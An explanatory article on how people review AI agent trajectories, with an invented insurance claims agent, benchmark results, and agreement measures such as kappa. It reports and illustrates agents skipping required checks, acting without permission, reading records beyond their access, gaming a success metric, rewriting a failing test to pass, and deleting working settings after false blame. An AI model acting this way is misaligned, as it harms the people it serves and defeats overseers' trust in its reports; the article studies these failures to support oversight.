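# Expert Review of AI Agent Trajectories and the Interfaces That Support It

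## Trajectories, and what it means to review one

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task through a series of its own actions, such as searching a database, running code, filling in a form or sending a message. Researchers have no agreed definition. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use that company's models, uses the working definition of an AI system with tools that let it take actions.

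A trajectory is the full, ordered record of an agent's run, kept by the software around the agent. It includes the instructions, the model's reasoning text, each tool call, each result and the final output. Engineers also call it a transcript, a trace or a log. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, defines a step in a trajectory as a thought, a tool call and an observation, meaning what the model wrote before acting, what it did, and what came back.

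### A claims agent that pays the right amount

Take an invented insurer that uses an agent to settle small home claims. A customer reports a burst pipe and sends a repair invoice for $2,400. The insurer's written procedure requires a check of the policy's exclusions (the circumstances in which the insurer does not pay) before any payment. The agent produces this trajectory:

| Step | Reasoning text | Tool call | Result |
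|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | I need the details of the claim. | Open claim | Burst pipe in kitchen; invoice for $2,400 |
| 2 | Next, the customer's cover. | Look up policy | Active; covers water damage; deductible $500 |
| 3 | Water damage is covered, so I subtract the deductible. | Calculate | $1,900 |
| 4 | The amount is settled and I can pay. | Issue payment | $1,900 sent |
| 5 | I will inform the customer. | Send message | Delivered: claim approved, $1,900 paid |

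Suppose no exclusion applies to this customer, so $1,900 is correct and the message is accurate. A test that compares the payment with the right answer passes the run, and so does a grader who reads only the claim and the final message. A claims handler who reads the steps sees that the agent did not check for exclusions before step 4. The agent paid the right amount only because no exclusion applied. If it later receives a burst pipe claim for a house that stood empty all winter, under a policy that excludes burst pipes in unoccupied homes, it may pay money the insurer does not owe.

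Each line of the reasoning text follows sensibly from the last, so only a reader who knows the procedure can notice that something is missing.

Mohammadi built a close parallel in a simulated customer-support desk. In one version of a run, the agent refunds the correct amount but skips the required eligibility check, and it sends the customer the same reply as in the version that includes the check. The refund tool processes the payment anyway, as a real payment system would. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, a 2026 paper with a rubric for reading records of agent runs, lists skipping required checks among clear policy violations.

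Current models produce many such runs in tests. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) simulates 47 real cases of patient advocacy, in which an advocate helps somebody get care that a clinician has recommended, for example by finding out which plan pays for a new walker and ordering it. Expert advocates specified the required outcomes and prohibited actions for each case. Fourteen models then attempted every case three times, while a program checked each action for permission and evidence as the agent took it. Of the 1,974 runs, 921 reached every required outcome, but in 254 of those (28%) the agent broke at least one procedural rule. The most common breach, in 164 runs, was acting without a necessary permission. Claude Opus 5 reached all the outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, but did so without breaking a rule in only 52.5%.

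A program applied the rules, so the 28% does not depend on anyone's reading of the runs. The figure may still be too low, because the simulations contain another 134 rules of conduct that require judgement about the transcript, and Vasudevan and colleagues left these out of the grade.

*Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) reports a much wider range. It examined three models on τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and retail service tasks, and classed 27% to 78% of the reported successes as corrupt, meaning that the agent completed the task but broke a procedural rule or misinformed the customer. This evidence is weaker because a language model did the grading, and the manual analysis of 131 cases also found faults in the benchmark itself, including contradictory scoring.

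Violations also differ in seriousness. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) examines runs with a perfect score on τ-bench's successor. In 11 instances, the agent did arithmetic in its own text when the rules required a calculator tool, which could introduce an unnoticed error. In 449 instances, across 128 of 140 runs by Claude, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message. The protocol forbade this, but doing it doesn't necessarily change the final database. Any count of improper runs therefore depends heavily on which rules it includes.

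Anthropic's guide advises that it is often better to grade what an agent produces than the path it took. It warns that tests for a fixed sequence of tool calls are brittle, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the designers did not anticipate. Mohammadi's results support this warning. A rule that required a set sequence of tools caught all 50 runs in which the agent had fetched the order a second time instead of the policy, but on a real agent's runs it flagged 27 of the 47 that the ordinary rule checker had passed.

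That is a reason to avoid fixed scripts, but the insurer still requires the exclusion check on every claim, whatever order the other steps come in. A reviewer has to distinguish steps the procedure requires from those that are merely usual, and the final output doesn't help with that. Anthropic's guide recommends that teams read a sample of transcripts every week.

### What "human in the loop" covers

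Companies and regulators often respond to the risks of agents by asking for a human in the loop, a phrase that covers several jobs. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, a law review article written before agents were in wide use, stressed how many roles regulators might expect this person to play. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the idea to three traditions that have since merged. In aviation the human prevents unintended harm, in the debate on autonomous weapons the human authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning the human's responses serve as training data.

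**Approving an action before it happens.** At step 4, the claims agent stops and asks a handler to approve a payment of $1,900. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also asks for approval by default, but users rely on this less as they gain experience. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that by 750 sessions the share exceeded 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns against 5% for new users, which Anthropic takes as a sign that they still watch it. Mitchell and colleagues are more worried and describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) goes further and claims that approving each action is inherently impossible when an agent plans and acts across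 a long task. Claude Code's default shows that this is too strong for short tasks, though Anthropic also expects approval to become less practical as the number of steps grows. The insurance request also shows the handler only the amount, which is correct, so the handler can't use it to detect a mistake elsewhere in the agent's work.

**Reviewing a finished run before its output is released.** The agent completes its work, but the insurer holds the payment and the message until a handler has read through the steps. The hold is essential because, if the agent has already done something irreversible before it asks, "the interaction is notification rather than control" (*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, 2026). *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) draws on a taxonomy from *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026), which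 distinguishes a person whose contribution the process needs to produce any output from a person who stands outside the process and can correct it. On this account, someone who must approve every output is the first kind, and provides no oversight if they approve everything as a matter of routine.

**Some reviewers read past runs to learn how the agent behaves.** A team at the insurer reads 200 of last month's claims, weeks after the payments went out, to find out how often the agent skips the exclusion check and on what sort of claim. One omission might be a fluke, but 40 would point to a fault in the agent's instructions or design. The team can't recall the payments, but it can use what it learns to change how the agent handles later claims. Faas and colleagues call this asynchronous oversight. They followed a case of it for three months, in which eight university tutors each read at least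 five anonymised conversations a week between students and an AI learning assistant, and recorded what the assistant should have done differently. Evaluators review old test records in the same way. For example, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a tool to search its old evaluation transcripts for cheating.

From here on, "review" means reading finished runs, either before release or afterwards. Advance approval of single actions comes in only for comparison.

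### How much there is to read

In October 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, described an analysis of its own test records. *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* outlines the work, and a longer research update gives the details. Nine models each attempted 71 cybersecurity puzzles ten times, which produced 6,390 transcripts. Many had more than 10,000 words, the equivalent of dozens of pages, and most contained between 100 and 800 messages.

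If half of those transcripts had 10,000 words each, that half would total about 32 million words. Reading it at 250 words a minute would take one person roughly 2,100 hours, or about a year of full-time work, not counting time to think about the material or read the other half.

AISI's researchers manually read a sample of failed attempts at ten of the puzzles. For the wider set, they counted messages and searched for keywords, and on a subset they also used automated judges (language models prompted to look for a stated behaviour). They found that about 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and that 95% of the model's messages in them were variants of a refusal to help. These runs had counted as failures in the pass rate, as though the model had tried the puzzles and could not solve them.

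AISI acknowledged that it had no tight protocol for the manual review and no sampling procedure that would bound how common a problem was across the full set. The models date from February 2024 to May 2025, so the findings about their refusals are out of date. Agents still produce long trajectories, though. In BABA-Bench, the 2026 test of patient advocacy, the average run took between 46 and 127 steps, depending on the model.

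The format of the raw record also makes trajectories harder to review. *Agent Trajectory Explorer* (Desmond, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a viewer built at IBM because the raw record is "not an ideal format for human analysis". The design of review screens has since become a research topic in its own right.

### How to measure a review

No organisation reads every trajectory, so it has to sample them, let an automated judge choose which to read, or do both. It then needs to know how much the process misses. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, a later guide to the same work, recommends reading at least a few transcripts by hand, then checking the judge's results against human labels, with several people labelling when the question is subjective. There are a few standard measures for this.

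The **base rate** is the share of all trajectories that are problematic. Suppose the claims agent handles 1,000 claims and skips the exclusion check in 50, so the base rate is 5%. A judge flags 80 of the runs, and 40 of those flags are right. Its **recall**, the share of problems it catches, is 40 out of 50, or 80%. Its **precision**, the share of its flags that are real problems, is 40 out of 80, or 50%.

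Precision is easier to measure than recall, because a reviewer only has to read the 80 flagged runs. Measuring recall requires knowing about the 10 bad runs that nobody flagged. Researchers avoid this problem by planting errors themselves, as Mohammadi did, so that they know the total from the start.

Precision also depends on the base rate, so a figure from a test set full of planted faults is a poor guide to precision in a live system where faults are rare. One judge in Mohammadi's experiment read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged 61.3% of the 300 faulty runs and 33% of the 100 clean ones, which is about 184 correct flags and 33 false ones, a precision of 85%. Mohammadi calculates that if only 5% of runs were faulty, the precision would be 9%. In 1,000 such runs, the judge would flag about 31 of the 50 faulty ones and about 314 of the 950 clean ones, and a human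 reviewer would have to read every flagged run.

Many judges give a score rather than a yes or no. **AUROC** (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well such a score ranks bad runs above good ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen good run, with ties counting half. For example, if two bad runs score 90 and 40 and three good runs score 70, 30 and 10, the bad run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one bad and one good run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. In *Willful Disobedience*, one automatic score reached 0.68 at telling failed runs from successful ones, which is better than chance but would still put about a third of such pairs in the wrong order. AUROC does not depend on the base rate, which makes it convenient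 for comparing judges, but a judge with a respectable AUROC can still have poor precision when problems are rare.

All of these measures depend on knowing which runs are bad. The standard is usually an expert's label, and experts differ. **Kappa** measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two claims experts read the same 100 trajectories and each flags 5 as problematic, with 2 flagged by both.

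| | Expert B flags | Expert B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert A flags** | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| **Expert A passes** | 3 | 92 | 95 |
| **Total** | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 2 + 92 = 94 runs, so raw agreement is 94%. But two people who each flagged 5 runs at random would also agree on most of them. Both would flag a given run with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and both would pass it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. Chance agreement is the sum, 90.5%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance by the most that was available above chance:

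kappa = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.035 / 0.095 ≈ 0.37

A kappa of 1 would mean perfect agreement, and 0 would mean agreement no better than chance. Almost all of the 94% agreement comes from the 92 runs that neither expert flagged. Agreement was much lower on the runs that matter, with both experts flagging only 2 of the 8 that at least one of them flagged. If each expert had flagged the same number of runs but none in common, raw agreement would still have been 90%, and kappa would have been slightly below zero.

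Kappa also depends on the base rate. If each expert had flagged 50 of the 100 runs, with 47 flagged by both, they would again disagree on 6 runs and agree on 94%. But chance agreement would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.88. Kappas from studies with very different base rates are therefore hard to compare.

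## What makes a trajectory problematic, and how far experts agree

### Six kinds of problem

Two reviewers can agree on which runs are bad only if they know what counts as bad. The skipped exclusion check is one kind of problem, and the hypothetical insurer could encounter at least five others.

| Problem | What it means | Example at the claims desk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outcome | The run leaves the world in the wrong state | The agent forgets the deductible and pays $2,400 |
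| Breach of required procedure | The agent skips or breaks a step that the rules demand | It pays without checking the exclusions |
| Unstated assumption | The agent fills a gap with a guess and does not say so | The invoice has no date, and the agent treats the damage as recent |
| Omission | The agent leaves out something the user needed | It rejects a claim and does not mention the deadline for an appeal |
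| Unauthorised action | The agent does something that nobody gave it permission to do | It cancels a customer's policy after a third claim |
| Gaming of the success test | The agent satisfies the measure of success without doing the work behind it | The insurer counts claims closed within a day, so the agent closes a difficult claim and opens a new one for the same leak |

Anyone who knows the right amount can spot a wrong payment. An omission is harder to spot because the trajectory contains no step for a reviewer to mark. An unstated assumption often reads like a fact in the reasoning text, and it may even be true. Gaming doesn't show in the insurer's statistics because the agent has satisfied exactly what they measure.

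These kinds of problem overlap. Acting without a required permission, as some agents did in BABA-Bench, is both a breach of procedure and an unauthorised action. Recording both is still useful because the remedies differ. Clearer instructions may prevent skipped checks, while unauthorised actions need tighter limits on the agent's tools, and gaming needs a better measure of success.

### Three hard cases

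Suppose the claims agent has to find out whether a house stood empty in January. It opens the customer's health insurance file, which the same company holds, and sees that a nurse visited the customer at home that month. The agent correctly concludes that somebody was living there and pays the right amount, but it has read medical records that no claims handler may open. The reviewer needs separate labels for the outcome and the conduct to record both facts, because a single pass or fail would leave one out.

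*You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) splits its scoring this way. Its benchmark has 365 tasks in which an agent does correct work and a later message falsely blames that work for a fault. In one task, a manager blames a website's security certificate setting and asks the agent to sort it out. The agent finds no replacement certificate and recognises that deleting the setting would cut off secure connections, but deletes it anyway. It should have left the setting alone and asked for evidence, because the facts that would settle the accusation are on an outside provider's dashboard, which it can't reach.

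A language model grades each trajectory for whether the agent accepted the blame and used the evidence it had. A program measures the harm separately by replaying later events on what the agent left behind. For the certificate, it attempts 60 secure connections. The worst of 14 recent models damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. The separate scores also identify runs in which the agent accepted the false blame but broke nothing, which a check of the final state alone would pass.

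In the opposite case, a sensible process leads to a wrong answer. The claims agent makes every required check, but the customer has forged the invoice well enough to fool an experienced handler, and the insurer pays for a repair that never took place. If the reviewer only marks the run as bad, the team may change an agent that followed its procedure. Several such payments would be a reason to change the procedure.

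A result can also be good enough for one user but not for another. In a 2026 opinion piece for the Hindustan Times, software engineer Spurthi Tallam gives the example of a public-service chatbot that correctly explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who relied on it would apply too late. Tallam argues that somebody in authority must first decide what the chatbot is meant to help people accomplish.

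Users sometimes disagree about an output because they want different things. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) asked nine practitioners to grade a language model's attempts to pick out well-known names from tweets. All nine had a rule against hashtags, but one wanted the model to ignore a name such as Nike if it appeared only as a hashtag, while another wanted the name included without the symbol. The same output was therefore wrong for one and right for the other, and more careful grading would not resolve the disagreement.

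### MAST, a taxonomy of failures

Some researchers have drawn up general lists of failures that others can reuse. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) presents one for systems in which several agents work together, called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri and colleagues built it from 150 trajectories using grounded theory, a social science method in which researchers derive categories from the material instead of starting with a fixed set. The taxonomy has 14 kinds of failure in three groups: faults in the system's design, misalignment between the agents, and inadequate checking of the work. Three annotators independently labelled 15 trajectories and reached a kappa of 0.88. The team also released more than 1,600 annotated trajectories from seven popular multi-agent frameworks.

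A kappa of 0.88 is high, but 15 trajectories is a small test, and a newcomer with only the written definitions might do worse. The categories also don't cover every failure in a new system. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applied MAST to three failures by groups of agents that were estimating probabilities. Two failures fitted the categories well. In one, pressure to agree suppressed a correct minority view, and in the other, later agents did not check the evidence from earlier ones. In the third, the agents converged on a midpoint, which no single category described cleanly.

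MAST has a more serious limit for the insurer because Cemri and colleagues counted a run as a failure only if the system did not achieve its task. A claim paid correctly without an exclusion check would not count. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) also draws its taxonomy from incorrect runs and states that it may miss problems in correct ones. An organisation that cares about procedure can use parts of these lists, but it also has to read its own successful runs.

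### Making a rubric from cases

A rubric is the set of written criteria reviewers use to grade a trajectory. The insurer can make one from its own cases in four steps.

First, claims handlers read a sample of runs and write a note in their own words on the first thing that went wrong in each. They stop there because later failures often follow from the first. If the agent misreads the deductible at step 2, the calculation at step 3 and the payment at step 4 will be wrong too, and writing a note for each step would count one fault three times.

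The handlers then sort the notes into groups. "Did not look at exclusions" and "looked at exclusions after paying" can go together as a missing or late check. A note about a message that promised full cover without mentioning the deductible belongs in a different group. Social scientists call the note-taking open coding and the grouping axial coding. Shankar and colleagues used both to analyse their recordings of the nine practitioners.

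The third step is to turn each group into a criterion that somebody else could apply, such as "Fail the run if the agent issues a payment before it has compared the cause of damage with the policy's exclusions. The order of the other steps does not matter." A criterion like "The agent should be careful with exclusions" leaves too much to the reader's judgment.

Some criteria need more than two levels. *Beyond Accuracy* (Kuroki, Mansouri and Schwaller, 2026) grades how well an agent predicts the result of a chemistry experiment before running it. The agent gets 0 if it makes no concrete prediction about how the rival explanations would differ, 1 if the prediction is vague (for example, that the rate should increase), and 2 if it says what a chemist would observe under each explanation, such as an early slowdown.

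In the last step, two handlers independently use the criteria to label a new set of runs. They calculate kappa, discuss the runs they labeled differently and rewrite any wording that caused disagreement. They need new runs because the criteria came from the first set and will fit it well.

### Criteria drift

Shankar and colleagues found that people keep changing their criteria while they grade, which they called **criteria drift**. The rubric may therefore still need to change after the steps above have brought the labels into agreement. The study used GPT-3.5 Turbo, which is long out of date, but the finding is about how people grade.

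The practitioners spent up to 40 minutes using a tool that turned their criteria into automatic checks. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new types of bad output, and five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two people first required every name the model extracted to be a proper noun. After they saw how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the names were proper nouns. Researchers at Microsoft have also seen users change their ideas of correctness while working with agents.

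Shankar and colleagues describe a catch-22 in which people need criteria to grade outputs but have to grade outputs to discover their criteria. One practitioner twice gave a bad grade to an output they did not think was bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have let the criteria settle, because the criteria depended on the outputs that people happened to see, and a new model will produce new outputs. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the law. Their evidence is limited, though, since nine developers graded a short task that had no official procedure. The insurer's exclusion check comes from a written rule, so it shouldn't change just because a handler has read 50 more runs. I expect more drift on a criterion such as whether a message to the customer is clear.

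Teachers face the same difficulty when they revise a marking scheme halfway through a pile of essays. If the insurer changes a criterion after labelling 80 runs, it has to recheck those labels, or at least record which version of the rubric each label used. Otherwise a change in the failure rate may come from the rubric rather than the agent.

### How far experts agree on outputs

Two large OpenAI projects published in 2025 show how often qualified people agree when they have clear instructions. Both grade a model's output, not the trajectory that produced it.

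*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) tested models on work from 44 occupations, such as legal documents, sales forecasts and engineering designs. Experts needed at least four years' experience in the occupation, and had 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check, training and a quiz. For 220 of the tasks, experts compared unlabelled pieces of work and said which was better, taking more than an hour per comparison on average. The blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

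Patwardhan and colleagues found that two experts agreed about 71% of the time. They scored each verdict 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two verdicts was 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a preference counted as half agreement. This formula does not correct for chance. Two people who picked a side by tossing a coin would reach 50%, so 71% is only about 42% of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

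Agreement was highest for the weaker models, whose work was easier to tell from a professional's. The best model in the study was Claude Opus 4.1, and models have improved a lot since, so experts may well find it harder to compare today's models with professionals.

HealthBench tests models' answers to medical questions against criteria written by physicians. Of its 262 physicians, 186 took part in a separate exercise to measure agreement, in which each judged, yes or no, whether an answer met a given criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed all 60,896 of these judgements, which cover 29,511 combinations of question, answer and criterion. Most combinations had two graders.

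The physicians agreed on 77.5% of the cases. But 77% of all the verdicts were "met", and two physicians who said "met" at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is therefore roughly 0.36. HealthBench's own analysis puts agreement between physicians at 55% to 75%.

Correcting for chance agreement also matters in the study by Mao and colleagues, where two reviewers decided whether each of the 365 tasks was ready for release. They agreed on 340 (93.2%), but kappa was only 0.64, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 81% agreement.

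Borgohain and Mariathas also examined why the physicians disagreed. The identity of the physician explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually strict or lenient physicians. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% came from the particular case, how a particular physician read it, or chance.

Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the question lacked context or was ambiguously phrased. They split on 13.4% where the question was clear but the medicine was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty. Physicians can apparently agree on how to answer even when the medicine is unsettled, provided they know enough about the patient. But missing information accounted for only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so most of the disagreement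 would remain even with better questions.

Some of the remaining disagreement may arise because the same physician would grade a case differently on another occasion. No physician in the exercise graded the same case twice, so its data can't be used to measure this. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists re-examined borderline breast biopsies and matched their own earlier diagnosis only 53% of the time.

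### Agreement on models and agreement on single traces

Kuroki and colleagues come closer to trajectory review because their experts read the agent's reasoning. The agent has five rounds of simulated experiments to work out which of 20 possible mechanisms governs a chemical reaction. Two researchers with chemistry training, both from the authors' laboratory, separately graded 60 reasoning traces, six from each of ten models. Each trace covered one round, and the researchers did not know which model had written it.

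The two experts' scores for the agent's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.651 across the 60 individual traces, where 1 means identical order and 0 means unrelated orders. When Kuroki and colleagues averaged each model's six scores and compared the ten averages, the correlation rose to 0.940.

A made-up example shows how both can be true. Two experts grade six runs from each of two agents on a scale of 0 to 2.

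| | Expert 1 | Expert 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 2, 2, 1, 2, 2, 1 (average 1.67) | 1, 2, 2, 2, 1, 2 (average 1.67) |
| **Agent B** | 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1 (average 0.50) | 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1 (average 0.50) |

The experts give the same score on only 4 of the 12 runs, but both rate agent A higher by the same margin. Each is sometimes a point too harsh or too generous, and these errors cancel out over six runs. Under the Spearman-Brown formula, which estimates the effect of averaging, a correlation of 0.651 rises to about 0.92 for averages of six traces, close to the reported 0.940. The formula assumes that the experts' errors are independent and that the real differences are between models, not between traces from the same model.

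So two experts could reliably tell the insurer which of several agents reasons better. They would agree much less on a single claim, and a reviewer deciding whether to release one payment can't average ratings over many claims.

The pattern did not hold for the other skill the experts graded, choosing an experiment that would separate the rival explanations. There the correlation was 0.727 on single traces and 0.596 across models. With only ten models, the second figure is very uncertain, and its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.264 to 0.913. The drop may be an accident of the sample. Or one expert may have consistently liked a particular model's style of experiment more than the other expert did, and averaging the model's six traces would not remove that difference.

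### Reliability and validity

Kappa and these correlations measure **reliability**, which is whether reviewers reach the same verdict. **Validity** is whether the verdict measures what the organisation cares about. Tallam points out in the Hindustan Times that five people who share a misunderstanding will agree consistently and still be wrong. If the insurer's rubric leaves out the exclusion check, two handlers could agree perfectly by passing every run of the claims agent.

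To test whether a rubric is valid, researchers need to compare its scores with something outside the rubric. Kuroki and colleagues had the true mechanism behind each reaction. Across the ten models, those with higher prediction scores tended to identify more mechanisms correctly (rank correlation 0.74), which supports the rubric. They then gave nine models a new prompt that spelled out the reasoning steps the rubric rewards. Average prediction scores rose for all nine, but the changes in accuracy ranged from a fall of 5.5 percentage points to a rise of 4.5, and none was clearly different from zero.

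Automated judges gave those scores, and the experts did not grade the runs with the new prompt. But an expert who reads only the reasoning could make the same mistake, because a model can write a more explicit prediction without choosing a more informative experiment. For the insurer, the outside check might be an audit months later of which payments it actually owed. That would reveal a rubric that rewards well-written reasoning over correct claims.

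### Settling disagreements

When reviewers disagree, many teams average the scores or take a majority vote. A majority vote needs at least three people, and 94.1% of the HealthBench cases had exactly two graders. A vote also doesn't show why the reviewers disagreed. In adjudication, someone looks into the disagreement and decides what to do about it.

The two reviewers should first record their labels separately, with the step that led to each verdict. The team calculates kappa before the reviewers discuss their labels, because a value calculated afterward would be too high. An adjudicator with authority over the procedure then reads the trajectory and both reviewers' reasons.

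Tallam distinguishes four causes of disagreement between reviewers, and the response depends on the cause. For example, if one reviewer missed a date, the adjudicator corrects the label. If the rubric omitted something essential, such as a deadline, the team adds it and rechecks earlier batches. If the user's request lacked important context, the agent should have asked for clarification instead of guessing. The HealthBench results suggest that it is worth checking for missing context early.

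The last cause is a conflict between priorities. Suppose one handler wants the agent to pay small claims quickly and another wants it to request a second photograph of the damage. Neither has misread the trajectory, and a third handler's vote would only add another preference. Tallam argues that the institution must make such a choice itself rather than leave it to the people it hired to label the runs.

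The team should keep the original labels next to the final decision. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that a record of how the experts split lets a benchmark distinguish a model that was wrong from one whose answer matched a minority of physicians. Few researchers publish this kind of detail. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers that evaluated long texts. More than half of the papers did not report whether their reviewers agreed, and fewer than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

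## Who should review agents in different industries

Claims handlers read the runs at the invented insurer because they know the procedure. Knowing the procedure is only one part of being competent to review an agent, and different people often have the other parts.

### What a competent reviewer needs

A reviewer needs to know the field, the organisation's own policy, and how agents fail. They also need to be independent of the people who built the agent and have the authority to reject its work.

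A claims handler who knows the field can see that an invoice for rotten floor joists doesn't fit a pipe that burst yesterday, because wood takes months to rot. A handler from another insurer would see that too, but wouldn't know that this insurer requires the exclusion check before payment. Local policy like this is usually the easiest knowledge to teach, since most of it is in writing.

Even experienced handlers may not know how agents fail. A human colleague who writes "I checked the policy" has usually opened it, but an agent can write this without opening anything, so the reviewer has to compare the agent's reasoning text with its tool calls.

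The person who wrote the agent's instructions may read the intended meaning into a doubtful step, and may also want the agent to do well. *FINCOSMOS* (2026), a test of finance agents in which a language model plays the user, had its sessions checked by two financial experts who had no part in building the system. The experts labelled everything separately and then discussed their disagreements. They also marked whether the first critical error in each session came from the agent, the simulated user or the evaluator, and someone who had built the evaluator might be reluctant to attribute errors to it.

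A reviewer has authority if rejecting a payment stops it. A claims handler can't use her expertise if her manager routinely overrules her or if she has only 90 seconds per claim.

### The argument for domain experts

The argument for having people from the field review agents depends on the premises that many of an agent's errors breach a professional standard and that only someone who works to that standard will notice them.

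In BABA-Bench, the test of patient advocacy, agents broke procedural rules in more than a quarter of their otherwise successful runs, which is good evidence for the first premise.

Older research on expertise supports the premise about who sees the errors. *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems* (2026) summarises studies in which chess masters recognised the best moves almost at once and radiologists made the right diagnosis over 90% of the time within their specialties. In *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025), an AI agent acting as an internal medicine doctor justified its answer only by calling a specimen "reddish" and "moist", and a specialist would notice how much that leaves out. But the accuracy in the older studies applies within a well-defined field, so a claims handler who has spent ten years on car accidents is not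 an expert on burst pipes.

Experts don't always have to read every run. In BABA-Bench, expert advocates wrote down what the agents must and must not do, and a program then found the breaches. Experts need to read the runs themselves where nobody can write the standard down precisely enough for a program to apply, as with the rules of conduct that the program left out.

Another serious objection to relying on domain experts is that they can miss problems an agent specialist would catch. Suppose an accountant asks a programming agent for a tax calculator. One of the program's tests keeps failing, so the agent rewrites the test to accept the wrong answer. The accountant tries a few ordinary cases, gets the right tax and approves the program. An agent specialist, knowing that agents sometimes tamper with tests, searches the trajectory for edits to the test files and finds the change in a minute.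 The specialist can often also catch an agent exceeding its scope by comparing its tool calls with its permissions, which requires no knowledge of tax law.

The accountant could learn to make these checks and the specialist could learn some tax, but until then each will miss problems that the other finds easily. The argument therefore justifies including a domain expert in the review, but not relying on that expert alone.

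### A comparison of six kinds of work

| Work | Typical hidden failure | Who would see it | Who may sign off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | The code passes its tests but breaks the project's conventions or another feature | A maintainer of that project | A maintainer with the right to merge code |
| Law | The advice is plausible but omits the best opposing argument | A lawyer who practises in that area and jurisdiction | The lawyer responsible for the client's matter |
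| Insurance | The amount is right but the agent skipped a required check | A handler who knows the policy and procedure | A handler with authority for that amount |
| Finance | The sums are right but the figures are out of date | An analyst who follows that company or market | The person who answers for the report |
| Security | The agent finds a real weakness but enters a system it had no permission to test | A security tester or agent specialist who has the agreed scope | The owner of the systems |
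| Scientific research | The experiments run correctly but don't support the conclusion | A researcher who works on the same question | The researchers who put their names to the paper |

The last column describes ordinary practice. Law or contract may require somebody more senior, as Arizona does for some health insurance decisions.

### Software and METR's maintainer study

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, tested whether the people who run software projects would accept code that passes automatic tests. It used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. An agent writes a fix for each problem, and tests check whether it works.

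METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects: two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest. They reviewed 296 changes by five models, covering 95 problems. Of these, 265 had passed the tests, and 31 had failed and were included to check the tests. METR also included 47 changes by human programmers that the projects had accepted years before. The maintainers didn't know whether a change came from a person or a model. They accepted each change or asked for more work, and gave a main reason if they turned it down.

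The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, about 32 of the 47. METR treated this rate as the realistic ceiling and scored the models relative to it, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. On that scale, the models scored an average of 24.2 percentage points higher on the tests than with the maintainers (standard error 2.7). METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

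Some of the rejected code worked but was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Those rejections support the argument for domain experts, because the tests don't check the project's own standards. In other cases, the change broke other code or didn't fix the original problem, which a good programmer from outside the project might also have noticed.

The study has several limitations. The agents had one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after feedback, so METR does not treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. The maintainers worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. Because there were only 47 human-written changes, the true ceiling could plausibly be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's error bars don't include that uncertainty. The models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer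 ones may do better.

OpenAI points out that the benchmark's tests, which come from real projects, can be too strict because programmers wrote them to validate one particular change. METR assumed that maintainers would reject any change that failed the tests. Its check of the 31 failed changes supports this, since valid code had failed the tests for only one of 27 problems. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. This is a good reason to distrust the benchmark's pass rates, but the maintainers' decisions still often differed from the test results for the same code.

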